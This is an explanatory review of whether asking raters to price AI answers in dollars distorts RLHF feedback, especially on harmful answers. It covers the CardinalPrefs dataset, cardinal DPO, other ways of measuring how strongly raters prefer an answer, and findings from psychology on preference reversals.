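# Whether putting money into the question changes how people judge AI answers

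## How people rate AI answers and where money can enter

Developers of AI chatbots train them partly on human opinion. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. People then judge its answers, and the developer uses those judgments to steer the model towards the kind of answer people approve of. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a person who judges answers for it is called a rater, or in some papers an annotator or labeler.

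Raters usually say only which of two answers is better, not how much better. To measure the difference, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked raters what the better answer was worth in dollars and released the replies as the CardinalPrefs dataset. Dollars are familiar and easy to add up, but asking about money may change the judgment that the researcher wants to measure. Work in psychology and economics gives some reason to expect this problem to be worst when an answer is harmful rather than just poor.

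### From a judgment to a retrained model

A user has a cake recipe that sets the oven at 180 °C and asks for the temperature in Fahrenheit. Answer A gives 356 °F. Answer B gives 324 °F because it leaves out the final step of adding 32. This error is a quality flaw, which is anything that makes an answer less accurate, clear or useful.

In the other, a user wants a letter that looks as if it came from his grandmother's bank, so that she will send him her password. Answer A declines and explains how a relative can get legal authority over an account. Answer B is a well-written, convincing letter that does what the user asked. Its flaw is ethical, meaning that the answer is harmful or wrong to give.

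The oven pair and the letter pair are clear-cut, but many real cases are mixed. Bad medical advice, for example, is both inaccurate and dangerous.

A developer collects thousands of such pairs, each with a rater's pick, and trains a reward model on them. This is a model that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that a rater prefers answer y₂ to answer y₁ at

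p = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' picks as likely as possible. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked, while a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. The developer then retrains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) also describes methods that skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the picks.

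A pick is ordinal feedback. It shows which answer is better but not by how much. The oven pair and the letter pair each yield one win for answer A, so the reward model can't learn from a single pick on each that fraud is more serious than a sunken cake. Cardinal feedback shows how much better one answer is than another, commonly through a score out of ten for each answer, though a price can also be used. The survey warns that cardinal ratings are noisier because people use the same scale in different ways.

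Even without money, the form of the question can change which answer people prefer. *Peering Through Preferences*, a 2024 paper, compared the preferences implied by separate scores (A got 5 and B got 3, so A wins) with people's choices when they compared the two answers directly. The two disagreed 60% of the time. People favoured denser answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing directly. So an experiment that finds a gap between dollar prices and simple picks needs a third group, which scores answers in numbers other than dollars, to show that money caused the gap.

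Raters may also be expected to apply the developer's judgment rather than their own. For its InstructGPT project, OpenAI wanted raters who saw things as its researchers did, and according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it tended to turn away those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Putting a price in the question fits poorly with this job, because the money is the rater's but the developer wants its own standards applied to the forged letter.

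### Prices, real and imagined

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person says they would pay for an improvement. For the oven pair, that is the most a rater says they would pay to get 356 °F instead of 324 °F. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least money a person says they would take to put up with a loss or to approve of something they dislike. For the letter pair, that is the least a rater says they would take to approve the forged letter.

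Either kind of answer can be stated or incentivised. An incentivised price can lead to a real payment, which gives people a reason to think about it, whereas a stated price costs them nothing. The standard method for incentivising answers is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, named after the three researchers who proposed it in 1964. The person names a bid, and then a price is set independently of the bid, usually by random draw. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the person buys at that price, not at the bid. Otherwise they don't buy.

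*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used the mechanism to sell people access to an AI tool for a task that paid $0.50 for success. If access is worth $0.25 to someone, their best bid is $0.25. A bid of $0.40 could make them buy at $0.35, which is more than access is worth to them, and a bid of $0.10 could make them miss the chance to buy at $0.20.

That works for a tool the bidder will use, but it is much harder to set up for the letter pair. A rater who pays for the correct oven temperature could use it to bake the cake, but refusing to forge the letter benefits somebody else's grandmother. WTP to remove an ethical flaw is therefore often closer to a donation than to a purchase, and a low figure could mean that the rater thinks the harm is small or that somebody else ought to pay to prevent it.

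### Four ways in

Money can serve purely as a rating scale, where raters answer in dollars but nobody offers or receives any. CardinalPrefs uses stated prices in this way.

Money can also be an offer, such as fifty dollars to approve the forged letter, which gives the rater a reason to change the verdict. For a rater who regards protecting old people from fraud as a sacred value, one not to be traded for money or other ordinary goods, the offer is what psychologists call a taboo trade-off.

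Money can also enter through the rater's pay. Whitfill and Slocum paid roughly $15 an hour, with bonuses for accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment on a safety dataset in which 90 raters could earn a bonus by answering every hidden check question correctly. Pay may make raters more careful, but it may also reduce their moral or intrinsic motivation, an effect called crowding out.

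Finally, money can be a cue in the setting, such as a price label beside the answer or a line about what the premium version costs. Other kinds of cues do change how people judge AI. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six language models and a page that described it accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. After three tasks the gap was smaller but still present, although the quality of the work depended only on the real model. This doesn't establish that a price would have the same effect, since the page made claims about how good the model was and a price is at most a hint.

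One study can combine these routes. For example, a rater who earns an hourly wage and names a price for a subscription encounters both pay and a dollar scale. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, show how to separate the effect of a dollar scale from the effect of incentives, though they did not study AI answers. They compared an ordinary rating scale, the same scale with incentives, and willingness to pay with incentives. Both sets of ratings predicted people's choices better than the prices did. Since this was true even when both measures had incentives, the dollar scale seems to be the source of the weakness.

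### What money could damage

Dollar questions may shift the average value raters give. Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying every value by the same positive number leaves the ranking of AI models unchanged, so training could continue as usual if raters exaggerated everything threefold. But an uneven shift would be a problem. If the letter flaw counts for ten times as much as the oven flaw on a points scale but only twice as much in dollars, a model trained on the dollar values will give up too much safety in exchange for better arithmetic.

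A changed ranking is more serious. It means the rater now prefers the other answer, or now thinks the oven mistake is the worse of the two flaws. This can happen even while the averages for most pairs stay the same.

Money could also add noise to the ratings. Raters may agree that the forged letter is much worse than the refusal and still name $5, $40 and $2,000, because they haven't been told how to convert "much worse" into dollars. The average may still be sound, but the developer needs many more ratings to estimate it.

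The last kind of damage comes from people who reject a pricing question instead of answering it. They leave a blank, write zero or name an absurdly large sum, which economists call a protest response. Its effect depends on how the developer handles it. Whitfill and Slocum train the reward model to minimize the squared difference between the stated price and the gap between the two answers' reward scores. Under that rule, a protest zero on the letter pair trains the model to score forgery and refusal equally, the opposite of what the rater meant. A protest of a million dollars outweighs everyone else's replies. If the developer discards all such responses, the data no longer include the raters who object most strongly.

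### Ethics as an interaction

People's judgments of ethical flaws may be unreliable even without money, so showing that their dollar judgments of those flaws are unreliable would not settle whether money is especially bad for ethical judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better in quality, but are more likely to form a judgment on the spot when a question is value-laden. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data that did not involve dollar judgments, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

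People also judge how an answer is delivered. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's reply was. The way the chatbot refused or complied accounted for about 22% of the variation in their ratings, while the intent of the person asking accounted for almost none. A curt refusal to forge the letter could be rated lower for its tone, whether the rating is in dollars or points.

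What is at issue is therefore an interaction, in the statistician's sense: the effect of money has to be larger for one kind of flaw than for the other. Suppose raters judge the same pairs twice, a week apart, and researchers count how often they reverse themselves. Write E for the share of reversals on ethical pairs and Q for the share on quality pairs, with the second verdict given either in points or in dollars. The quantity of interest is

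(E in dollars − E in points) − (Q in dollars − Q in points)

Suppose raters reverse themselves on 5% of quality pairs and 15% of ethical pairs when they use points, and on 10% and 20% when they use dollars. Ethical judgments are less consistent in both cases, but dollars add five percentage points to each type, so the interaction is zero. If the dollar figures were 10% and 35%, the interaction would be 15 points, and a developer would have good reason not to use prices when collecting safety data. The same subtraction works for noise and for missing answers. It requires all four measurements, so a study that covers only harmful answers, or only dollars, is not enough.

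### Dollars and ratings for the same AI answers

Two experiments from May 2026 come close to directly testing money as a rating scale. In the larger one, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a language model side by side, without knowing which was which, in four rounds on different themes. After each round they ranked the four versions, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each version. The instructions described a real purchase under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules, but the researchers call the bids hypothetical and explained at the debriefing that they could not supply any subscriptions.

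Ratings and dollar bids put the four versions in the same order. People rated the best version 5.78 points higher than the generic model and bid $0.43 a week more for it. A person's ratings and bids favoured the same version 72.3% of the time. Ratings and rankings, neither of which involves money, agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time, on a slightly smaller set of rounds. By this measure, switching from ratings to dollars changed people's favourites no more than switching to ranks did. However, people gave all these answers in one sitting and may have carried their ratings over into their bids.

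Some people bid high for everything and others bid low. After Kirk and colleagues allowed for model, theme and technical errors, such differences between people made up 62% of the remaining variation in bids, compared with 23% for ratings. Based on the variances they report, the best version's lead over the generic one within one person's judgments was about 0.28 standard deviations in dollars and 0.26 in ratings. Dollars were as precise as ratings for comparing judgments by the same person, but less precise for comparing judgments across people.

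Zeros made up 18.2% of the bids and came largely from people who bid zero repeatedly. A zero could be a protest or a lack of interest in paying for a chatbot, and the data can't distinguish the two. People who did better on the test questions about what a buyer would pay also bid less and bid zero more often, so some of the higher bids may reflect confusion about the rules.

The experiment tells us little about ethics. Its themes included controversial subjects and personal values, and neither changed which versions people preferred, by any measure. But an answer about a controversial subject isn't necessarily harmful, and nobody in the study had to price anything like the forged letter. Participants priced a week's subscription rather than the repair of a flaw.

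The smaller experiment appears to find the opposite. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) asked 117 Americans to rate texts from four chatbots on clarity, tone, prose, conciseness and originality, and then to bid up to $15 for access to the one they chose. An extra point for prose and originality on a seven-point scale was associated with a $0.52 higher bid (standard error $0.65), a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Karim concludes that people notice style but do not pay for it.

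The design was unlikely to show much else. Each person made only one bid, for their favourite, so the analysis had to compare bids between people, where *PRISM-X* found them least informative. Karim acknowledges that no money changed hands, and 12.8% of participants bid zero. The tasks were explaining opportunity cost, writing an email to a manager and choosing between two holidays, none of which raised an ethical issue.

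Some raters in CardinalPrefs measured improvements in dollars, and others measured them against a reference improvement. This might have allowed another comparison, but Whitfill and Slocum pooled the two sets of answers without comparing them. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which people judge both harmful and merely poor AI answers, once in dollars and once without.

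## Asking raters what a better answer is worth: the CardinalPrefs dataset

A new version of a chatbot is rarely better than the old one on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test pairs through an ordinary training run on raters' picks. The model's average error fell, but its error on 27% of the pairs was higher than at the start. The run improved some answers and made others worse, and the picks contained no information about which of these tradeoffs were worth making.

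### A proof with two prompts

Suppose a developer can release one of two models, which differ only in their answers to the oven and letter prompts. Model 1 refuses to forge the bank's letter but gets the oven temperature wrong. Model 2 gets the temperature right but forges the letter. Ana, a developer who worries about fraud, prefers Model 1. Ben, who runs a cooking app and cares most about recipes, prefers Model 2.

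Ana and Ben agree that 356 °F is a better answer than 324 °F and that refusing is better than forging, so raters who apply either developer's standards will submit the same picks. An algorithm that receives only those picks must return the same model to both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

In symbols, let π₁ and π₂ be the two models and F = {π₁, π₂} the set the developer can choose from. Model π₁ gives the better answer to prompt x₁ and π₂ the better answer to prompt x₂. Ana's preference is π₁ ≻ π₂ and Ben's is π₂ ≻ π₁, although they rank the answers to each single prompt identically. Their ordinal datasets are then the same, D_Ana = D_Ben, and any training algorithm f must satisfy

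f(D_Ana, F) = f(D_Ben, F)

The algorithm fails Ben if it returns π₁ and Ana if it returns π₂. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that no algorithm trained only on picks can select the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more picks doesn't help.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that training on picks usually selects a bad model. When one model is better on every prompt, picks are all a developer needs. The theorem supports measuring how strongly raters prefer an answer, but measuring it in dollars needs a separate argument. If Ana's raters could mark the refusal as "much better" and the correct temperature as "slightly better", while Ben's raters did the reverse, the two datasets would differ and the proof would no longer work.

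### Why agreement among raters is a poor measure of strength

A defender of picks could reply that the Bradley–Terry model already turns them into strengths. Rearranged, its formula gives the gap between two scores as

r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that a rater picks y₂. The more often people pick an answer, the larger its lead.

Whitfill and Slocum object that this probability can badly misrepresent importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. If 99 raters in 100 pick the better answer in each case, the formula gives it the same lead of about 4.6 points both times.

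They add that preference datasets usually contain one pick per pair, and nobody can work out a percentage from a single pick. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) shows that this second objection is only partly right. A reward model tends to give similar scores to similar answers, so it can combine evidence from many related pairs. In simulations with known preference strengths, Bradley–Terry models recovered some of them from picks alone.

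But Kaufmann and colleagues also describe a limit that closely matches the two-prompt proof. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices don't show how a gap between two poems compares with a gap between two programs. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't weigh a wrong oven temperature against a forged letter.

### Training a model on prices

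To supply the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum ask a rater for w, the stated WTP to move from the worse answer y to the better answer y′. They then choose reward scores that make the following sum, taken over all pairs, as small as possible:

Σ (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

If a rater would pay $1 for the right oven temperature and $20 for the refusal, training pushes the two score gaps towards 1 and 20. A predicted gap of 15 on the letter pair would add (15 − 20)² = 25 to the sum. With gaps of 1 and 20, Model 1 beats Model 2 by 19 points, as Ana wants.

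A second theorem states that this procedure always selects the best available model, given enough data. The proof requires a price for every pair of answers to every prompt, and each price must equal the true difference in value between the two answers. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change which model is selected, because every model answers the same prompts.

For most of their experiments, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot without a separate reward model and takes less compute. DPO gives each answer an implicit score, β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the model in training is to produce the answer than the starting model is. The developer chooses the value of β. Ordinary DPO adjusts the model so that the picked answer has the higher score. The cardinal version, CDPO, adjusts it so that the difference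 between the two answers' scores comes close to w.

### The prices and what they contain

Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers who had rated chatbots before, priced more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The answers came from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, raters put the better answer on top and entered how much they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. They reported that pricing a pair took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just picking the better answer.

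The size of these prices often makes sense. Whitfill and Slocum give one randomly drawn example of a high price and one of a low price. The high price, 6.34, is for getting a full list of data structures instead of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. The low price, 0.13, is for the difference between two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family", one a little more formal and informative than the other.

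After rescaling, the distribution of prices had a single peak and thinner tails than the logistic curve, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This evidence is weak because the model's logistic assumption is about the randomness in repeated choices between the same two answers, not about how true gaps vary across thousands of different pairs.

As a third check, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on prices and another on picks, then measured how well each predicted unseen prices. The model trained on prices had a 55.92% smaller mean squared error. They reason that the two errors would have been similar if the prices had added only noise. But a model trained to minimize squared error learns to predict gaps of about the average size, and this alone would give it an advantage even if raters had typed their amounts at random. A better control would keep the picks, shuffle the amounts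 among the pairs and train again. Kaufmann and colleagues ran a control of this kind on their own measure of strength.

Agreement between raters was modest, with "congruence" of about 67% on a small separate set of pairs. The paper doesn't specify whether this figure covers the amounts or only the choice of the better answer. Each pair in the training data had a single rater, so an unusual price went into training with no second rating to compare it with. Bonuses also depended on congruence, which gave raters a reason to enter the amount they expected others to enter.

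Whitfill and Slocum omit several facts that matter for harmful answers. They don't report how many pairs came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data or give separate results for those pairs. They also don't report how many raters typed zero, left a blank or refused to name a price, so we can't tell how common protest responses were, if there were any. Both examples printed in the paper concern quality. The dataset's value for safety training therefore has to be inferred from its performance on ordinary questions.

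### Three experiments

The first experiment tested whether prices predict which model a rater prefers overall. Experienced raters judged two models that differed on three prompts. For each prompt, they picked the better answer and named a price. They also said which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO then each chose a mixture of the two models, with weight θ on the first and 1 − θ on the second. A method was right if it put more than half the weight on the model the rater preferred.

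Both methods adjust only θ. If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, the difference in implicit scores is β ln(θ / (1 − θ)) on all three prompts. DPO therefore favours the model that wins at least two prompts, while CDPO favours the one with the larger total price. The experiment tests whether a rater's overall verdict follows the number of wins or the sum of the prices.

CDPO matched the rater's verdict in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%, a difference of 6.98 percentage points with a standard error of 1.44. The two methods chose different models in only 48 cases. In those, CDPO matched the verdict 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%, which is the 58-point gap that Whitfill and Slocum highlight.

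Those percentages correspond to 44 and 16 correct choices, which add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as correct when a rater considered the two models equally good. This must have happened 12 times. In the other 36 cases, the rater's preference matched CDPO's choice 32 times and DPO's 4 times. That difference is large enough to be convincing, at least for these raters.

It is less clear that the prices predicted the verdicts because they were in dollars. The same person supplied the prices and the overall verdict, and could have added up the prices before giving the verdict. The standard errors treat the 401 cases as independent, although a small group of raters seems to have produced them. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results. Most importantly, no group of raters gave the strength of their preferences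 in points instead of dollars. A total of three scores out of ten might have predicted the verdicts just as well.

The second experiment replaced human prices with scores from a reward model, which rated pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. CDPO used the exact gap between the two scores, while DPO used only which answer scored higher. Both methods trained the same small language model, Mistral-7B, and the reward model then graded the results. CDPO's final mean reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and after 2,000 training steps it already scored higher than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large score gaps.

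From this, Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal feedback would be the better choice even if a developer could collect only a tenth as much of it. This would follow only if people's prices were as exact as a computer's scores. The experiment shows how useful it is to know the strength of a preference without error, so it sets an upper limit on how much dollar values could help. The researchers had also already fine-tuned the reward model on CardinalPrefs, so it was not an entirely independent judge.

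The third experiment trained Mistral-7B on the real CardinalPrefs data. To sort the results, an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the importance of each difference from 1 to 10 and classified it as mainly substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on picks (DPO) | Trained on prices (CDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the rater's preferred answer, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the rater's price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
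| Same, weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, prices did not help the model identify better answers in general, but they did help on the pairs that raters or Claude considered important. The gain on Claude's ratings is useful evidence for the prices, since Claude used a scale without dollars. Training on picks did better on style, by 11 points. Whitfill and Slocum see this as wasted effort in DPO, spent on trivial improvements. A developer might disagree, because a small improvement in style can matter to a user who sees it in every conversation, even if nobody would pay much for it in a single answer.

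The sizes of these effects are uncertain, and the paper gives no margins of error for this experiment. Several of the figures are close to or below the 50% expected by chance. The figures also vary greatly with β, which was 0.1 in the main results. At 0.01, CDPO rose to 65.0% on equally weighted pairs and 75.6% on price-weighted pairs, compared with 50.0% and 47.2% for DPO. At 0.25, both methods fell to 34.0% on equally weighted pairs. CDPO stayed ahead on the price-weighted measure at all three settings, so the direction of that result is more consistent than its size. On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other.

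### The case for dollars

The best argument for using money is that dollar amounts can be added and multiplied, since five dollars is five times one dollar. Training has to weigh one large improvement against several small ones, so the numbers must mean the same thing on every prompt. On a 5-point scale, an answer that scores 5 isn't five times as good as one that scores 1, and two raters may disagree about what a 3 means. Raters also handle money every day, so researchers don't need to teach them the scale.

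A price also has no upper limit. On a scale that stops at "much better", raters could give the same label to replacing "#NAME?" with a real answer and to refusing to help a fraudster. In dollars, they can value the second a hundred times as much as the first. Whitfill and Slocum also point to hundreds of earlier willingness-to-pay studies in the laboratory and the field. Their raters only have to value the difference between two answers, which should be easier than giving each answer an absolute score.

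The arithmetic assumes what economists call quasi-linear utility, which means that each dollar is worth the same to a rater however many the rater has already spent. This is reasonable for small sums. But someone who would pay $1 to correct a spelling mistake, and thinks the forged letter is ten thousand times worse, probably can't spend $10,000 on one chatbot answer. The rater will name a smaller sum, and the data will understate the difference. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each rater's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, which can adjust for one rater being richer than another but can't restore large differences that a single rater's budget has reduced.

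Payment was also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues to argue that real and imagined payments usually give broadly similar results. But people may exaggerate some prices more than others. Raters can express disapproval of a fraud, without spending anything, by naming a large imaginary payment to stop it. Few people feel the urge to do this about an oven temperature. This would push prices for ethical issues up, while limited budgets push them down. The CardinalPrefs experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

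The raters' answers also stand in for the developer's preferences, which are the ones that matter in the theorems. Whitfill and Slocum explicitly set aside the problem of combining many people's preferences. But raters are instructed to say what they themselves would be happy to spend, even when the harm would fall on a third party. Asking how much the developer ought to spend on each improvement would fit the theory better, though raters might find that question stranger.

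The familiarity of dollars may have drawbacks as well as benefits. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, a paper on consumer decisions rather than AI answers, proposes that asking people to name a price leads them to consider outside standards, such as the market price of similar goods, as well as their own preferences. This could make prices steadier, because they would depend less on which other options are shown. It could also lead raters to base their answers on the cost of a chatbot subscription. That cost might be a sensible guide to the value of a clearer recipe, but it has no obvious connection to the harm done by a forged letter.

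### Measuring strength without money

Raters can also express the strength of a preference in words. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five raters per pair whether one answer was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. Raters could not declare a tie, but they could choose "neither response is valid" when both answers were too bad to compare, and the researchers excluded those judgments. The CardinalPrefs instructions include no similar option, which would let raters reject a comparison without typing a misleading number.

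Asking for judgments in words did not make raters agree. Agreement among the raw labels was only 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wang and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropping pairs on which raters still differed widely or whose average label was zero. Removing disagreement is bound to raise the score, so the raw figure is the better guide to how hard the task is.

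They then compared ways of using the strength labels. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't use them. It minimizes the penalty −ln σ(Δr), where Δr is the gap between the two answers' scores and σ converts that gap into a probability. The alternatives use a number m, which is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the strength of the label. One subtracts m from Δr, so a stronger label requires a larger gap. The other multiplies the penalty by m, which has much the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour the better of two answers, ordinary training scored 91.5. Subtracting m left the score unchanged, and multiplying by m raised it to 92.7.

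Training on separate scores for each answer did about as well, at 93.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters less than whether training uses all the information in it. If this also holds for feedback given as amounts of money, a developer could get much of the benefit of CardinalPrefs from ordinary labels.

The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are still guesses. Nobody has shown that "much better" is three times "slightly better", which is Whitfill and Slocum's complaint about rating scales. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learn the spacing from the data instead. Their model divides the range of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each label. The most likely label for a gap is the one for the interval it falls in, and training adjusts the thresholds between intervals together with the scores. On RewardBench the model made 282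 errors, against 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. On 448 unseen pairs it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time.

Learned thresholds also adjust for raters who use a scale too generously. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label by one step, performance hardly changed, because the thresholds moved to compensate. The method was less dependable on RewardBench's safety questions, where its best version beat the hand-set alternatives in only two of the six combinations of three language models and two training datasets.

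Thresholds don't fully resolve the objection to Bradley–Terry either. The method estimates spacing from how consistently raters give each label, so it still measures in units of human disagreement. It also can't separate two pairs that everyone marks "much better". The spreadsheet error and the forged letter could both end up in that top category, and only an open-ended scale would show the difference between them. That scale could be in dollars, but it could also be in multiples of a reference improvement, which some CardinalPrefs raters used.

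Another approach is to infer the strength of a preference from how long the rater takes to choose. People often choose faster when their preference is stronger, and the time can be recorded without extra work. Because times also depend on reading speed and answer length, Kaufmann and colleagues compare them only within groups, such as the choices of a single rater, and use only their order. In simulations, their method matched a standard Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83% as much data.

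Kaufmann and colleagues found that response times were not a useful guide to preference strength in real ratings from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers. The workers also had to give reasons and fill in other judgments, which may have hidden the time they spent deciding. Explicit labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added 0.6 percentage points on the newer RewardBench 2, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Agreement among the four people who judged each pair added 3.0 points. But agreement has the weakness that Whitfill and Slocum identified, since people can be unanimous even when the only difference is a spelling mistake.

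These small gains may understate how much strength of preference matters, because RewardBench gives no extra credit for avoiding a serious mistake. Whitfill and Slocum's prices also added only half a percentage point when they counted every pair equally. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* proves that finer labels reduce a reward model's capacity to fit random noise. However, *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* includes an analysis of HelpSteer3, a later dataset of human feedback, in which simple picks already held most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference. That analysis, too, mainly measures which answer people prefer. A fair comparison of dollars and labels would have to weight mistakes by their seriousness, using a measure derived from neither.

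The existing labels would also need to cover harmful answers, but Wang and colleagues used data that earlier researchers had filtered to remove unsafe content. Their raters therefore never had to decide whether helping with a fraud was "slightly" or "much" worse than refusing.

Raters could make such judgments without a numerical scale by comparing two improvements directly, saying whether correcting the oven temperature matters more or less than refusing to forge the letter. Kaufmann and colleagues draw on a 1955 result by the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, showing that a complete ordering of such differences is enough to recover strengths up to a choice of unit and zero point. The result assumes a rich set of options and differences that add up consistently, with none infinitely larger than another. A person who regards preventing fraud as a sacred value may reject the last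 assumption, and would then be unable to give a finite dollar price either.

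## Air quality against consumer goods: when pricing reverses a ranking

A rater might offer $3 for the correct oven temperature and $2 for the refusal to forge the letter, yet say the refusal matters more when comparing the two directly. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when the ranking of two options changes with how people are asked about them. This has not been tested on AI answers, and the closest evidence is about air pollution.

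### Cleaner air or a better camera

Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993), in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*, asked people to value improvements in air quality and in consumer goods in two ways. One was to state the most they would pay for each improvement. The other was to compare two improvements and say which they would pay more for, or which was more valuable to them. People favoured the consumer goods when they stated prices but favoured air quality when they compared the improvements.

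In an experiment described in Slovic's *The Construction of Preference*, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports a similar result for cleaner air in Denver and a video recorder added to a television. People overwhelmingly picked the air when they compared the two, but most would pay more for the recorder when they priced each separately.

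All four researchers also belonged to a larger team that surveyed Denver households by post in 1989. Schulze, McClelland and colleagues (1993) describe the survey in *Improving Accuracy and Reducing Cost of Environmental Benefit Assessments*. The team first had 25 students price several upgrades. It then used three of them: a camera upgrade, which the students valued at $42.40 on average, a television upgrade ($77.60) and an air improvement ($66.60). In the survey, 122 households priced all three, and 126 others compared the air improvement with each of the other two.

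Most households favoured air quality over the goods by either method, so the overall ranking did not reverse. But households that named prices favoured the goods more often, and the difference was highly significant for both the camera and the television. With ties excluded, it remained significant only for the camera.

The households that made comparisons were also thinking about money, because they were asked which improvement they would pay more for, but they didn't have to name an amount. No group gave scores out of ten, so the survey can't show that asking for dollar amounts is worse than asking for scores.

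Protest responses could also explain part of the gap. Across the seven versions of the survey that asked for prices, 283 of 812 households gave no positive amount for cleaner air, and only three said it had no value to them. The others said they weren't responsible for the pollution or gave no reason. A household that prices the camera as usual but refuses on principle to pay for cleaner air will appear to prefer the camera, even if it doesn't.

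### Compatibility and prominence

Irwin and colleagues predicted the reversal from two effects that psychologists had already found in other decisions. One is the compatibility effect, in which people give more weight to features that resemble the scale they are answering on. A question in dollars draws attention to features already given in dollars, which people can turn into an answer more easily.

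Slovic describes a demonstration at a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each was worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one. They seem to have started from the large prize and adjusted too little for the poor odds. In a later experiment, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were not money but goods such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

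*Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations* (Chapman and Johnson, 1995) provides better evidence that the unit itself matters. Participants valued health items, such as a treatment that gives perfect eyesight, and commodities, such as a day's holiday in Bermuda. They favoured the commodities when valuing in money and the health items when valuing in life expectancy. Both methods require a number, so having to name one can't explain why the order changed.

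The prominence effect is people's tendency, when choosing between two options, to favour the one that is better on the attribute they consider most important. This is easier than working out an exact trade-off, and easier to justify. In an experiment on road safety that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Others saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

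A small invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a household gives a better camera 8 points for private use and 1 for public importance, and gives cleaner air 4 and 6. With weight w on private use, the value of each improvement is

value = w × private use + (1 − w) × public importance

| How the household answers | Weight on private use | Better camera | Cleaner air |
|---|---|---|---|
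| Equal weights | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Names a price | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Chooses one | 0.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The camera ranks above clean air whenever w is above 5/9 (about 0.56). The household's opinion of the two stays the same, but w depends on how the household is asked. Compatibility raises w when the household names a price, because private goods resemble things with price tags. When the household chooses instead, clean air seems the nobler cause, so prominence lowers w.

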